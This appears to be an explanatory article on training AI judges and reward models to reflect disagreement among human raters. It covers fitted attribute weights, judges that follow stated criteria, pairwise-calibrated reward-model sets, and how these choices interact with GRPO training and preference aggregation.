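Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and b allows for a general leaning towards A or B. In the workout example, suppose b = 0 and d is +1 if the attribute favours A and −1 if it favours B. Specificity favours B and insight favours A, so with a weight of 1 on specificity and 0.5 on insight, the sum is −0.5 and A wins with probability 0.38. If the weights are swapped, A wins with probability 0.62, even though each attribute still favours the same response.

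The weights can be fitted to a target group's labels without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues fitted a separate set for each of 17 data sources, which raised average agreement with the sources' labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. For four judges they also compared this with fine-tuning the model itself:

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | New weights, 256 labels per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | New weights, all labels |
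|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

Fitting new attribute weights was clearly better than fine-tuning when there were few labels, which makes it attractive for small groups of readers. With all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning was better for three of the four judges. Comparing a pair on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 judge calls, but fitting only the six most important attributes gave almost the same accuracy.

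The 85.9% figure overstates how much the judges agreed on attributes. It leaves out comparisons on which a judge changed its answer when the responses swapped places, and these are likely to be the difficult ones. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. Part of their disagreement was therefore about facts, which no weighting of the attributes can resolve.

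Like the AI judges, seven people agreed more on attributes (93%) than on winners (58%). But they judged only 21 contested cases, which the researchers had picked by hand.

### Judges that follow stated criteria

Another option is to write the priorities into the judge's instructions. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from 10,794 comparisons that Chatbot Arena users made between responses to creative and everyday requests. Two annotators reviewed 50 of these comparisons and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them.

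Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest two sets of criteria for every pair of responses, one that would lead someone to prefer A and one that would lead someone to prefer B. They then trained small models to pick the winner under a given set. Each pair appears with both sets, so the right answer depends on the criteria and not on which response is generally more popular.

Jia and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Popular taste also interfered with general judges' decisions. On new topics, GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criteria supported the user's actual choice and 89.3% when they opposed it. The trained model scored 97.0% and 97.5%. When the researchers trained the same starting model on the users' votes without any criteria, its choices matched only 62% to 65% of new votes, hardly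 better on average than before training.

GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at the two responses, so "prefers concise answers" may only describe the shorter one. The 95% therefore measures whether a model can follow a criterion, not whether it can predict people's choices. It also doesn't show that real users could state criteria that predict their own choices. A parent, for example, may not know that jokes matter to them until they read a story without any.

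Changing the criterion can nearly reverse a ranking. Jia and colleagues ranked 12 chat models under a preference for depth and again under a preference for brevity, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.83. DeepSeek-R1 came first for depth and last for brevity, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite. A single leaderboard would have to leave out one of these rankings or average them.

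### A set of reward models that votes like the public

Sometimes developers know that people disagree but don't know who they are or what they value. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several scalar reward models so that, on every pair of responses, the share of models preferring each response equals the share of people preferring it. A set of models that meets this condition is pairwise calibrated. For the bedtime stories, three of five equally weighted models should prefer the funny one.

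The set can be smaller than the population. If developers could copy the tastes of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in the share would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, it would be at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even when the true shares are known.

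In practice, the procedure builds the set one model at a time. It trains the first model on the recorded vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, then readjusts the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than the best possible single model that only predicts winners.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. If a share m of people hold the majority view on a pair, a model that picks the majority's choice has a squared error of (1 − m)², while predicting an even split has an error of (m − 0.5)². The first error exceeds the second by 0.75 − m, so predicting an even split for every pair beats the benchmark whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The result is more impressive on a set of Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%. A fairer comparison would be with a single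 judge that outputs probabilities.

Each model in the set ranks all responses by its own standard, so it represents a coherent point of view, which a single probability can't. A developer can then train a separate chat model on each. Halpern and colleagues prefer this to asking one model to play different people, because studies have found that such role-play is often inconsistent or stereotyped. That finding is also a reason to be cautious about the persona labels in *Judging with Confidence*.

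However, the points of view may not belong to any real annotator. Suppose half the annotators prefer funny stories to tender ones, and half prefer short stories to long ones. The same people may hold both preferences, or no one may. Votes without names are not enough to distinguish these cases, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge.

There is also a proof that developers can remove models with extreme views while keeping the set nearly calibrated. Removing them offers some protection against a model that favours harmful answers, but someone must again decide which minority counts as extreme.

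### Pairs with a known better response

The last option is to avoid disputed votes altogether. Developers can pair a correct answer with a wrong one or, as J1 does, pair an answer to the original request with an answer to a distorted version of it. These labels are cheap and mostly reliable, and a reward of 0 or 1 suits them.

Labels based on correctness teach a judge little about taste. Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models that scored from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2, which mostly measures correctness. On Arena users' choices, all seven scored between 60% and 69%. The same model came first on both tests, but the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 25 points to less than nine. The model with the lowest correctness score, 59.0%, matched users slightly better than one that had scored 71.8%.

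A constructed pair shows that an error is bad, but not how much detail is too much, whether a joke suits a letter of condolence, or whether a reader would accept a small inaccuracy for a clearer explanation. Developers could build pairs for these questions too, but they would have to choose the winners themselves, replacing the annotators' taste with their own.

Constructed pairs may be most useful when combined with fitted priorities. Cao and colleagues' judges disagreed most about correctness and factual accuracy, which judges can learn well from constructed pairs. Developers could train a judge to detect provable differences using these pairs, then use a few hundred human votes to learn how much each difference matters to a given group. None of these projects has tried this.

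### Doesn't training still need one number?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that it makes no difference to the chat model trained with the judge. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so the chat model will learn to produce whichever response gets the highest reward, regardless of what the judge outputs about disagreement.

One reply is that the judge's stated probability is already a number, and works better as a reward than a verdict does. If the judge gives the funny story 0.6 and the tender one 0.4, their rewards differ by 0.2 instead of 1, which lets other goals count for more. A separate penalty of 0.3 for a factual error would outweigh a difference of 0.2, but not a difference of 1.

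A calibrated judge helps only up to a point. With nothing else in the reward, the chat model still gets the highest reward by always writing the funny story. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, a model that starts out writing both kinds of story equally often would favour funny ones by 55 to 1 under rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, compared with hundreds of millions to 1 under rewards of 1 and 0. Standard GRPO removes even this difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the responses in a group receive 0.6 and half receive 0.4, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. The chat model therefore benefits from a calibrated judge only if developers drop the division in the chat model's training as well.

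The reward can also depend on the reader. A judge with stated criteria gives one reward for a parent who wants jokes and another for a parent who wants calm, and the chat model can learn to respond to each. This requires readers to reveal something about themselves, and it may give people only what they already like.

Halpern and colleagues propose a third option, which is to train several chat models, each with its own reward. The system can then show the reader a range of answers, let the reader choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. With random choice, 60% of parents would receive the funny story and 40% the tender one. This preserves variety across many requests, but on average only 52% of parents would get the kind they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone received the funny story. Random choice therefore suits brainstorming better than a request for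 one bedtime story. For highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues suggest a neutral answer or sometimes a refusal.

If developers want one chat model and one reward for everybody, they have to decide how to weigh people's preferences against each other. Suppose 60% of parents rank three stories funny, gentle, tender, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Majority rule picks the funny story, which is the last choice of 40% of parents. A rule that protects the least satisfied group would pick the gentle story, which nobody ranks last. A judge with accurate probabilities would output 60% for funny over gentle, gentle over tender and funny over tender. It would output the same three figures if every parent were unsure and made each of those choices 60% of the time, so developers who want to protect a minority also need to record who cast each vote.
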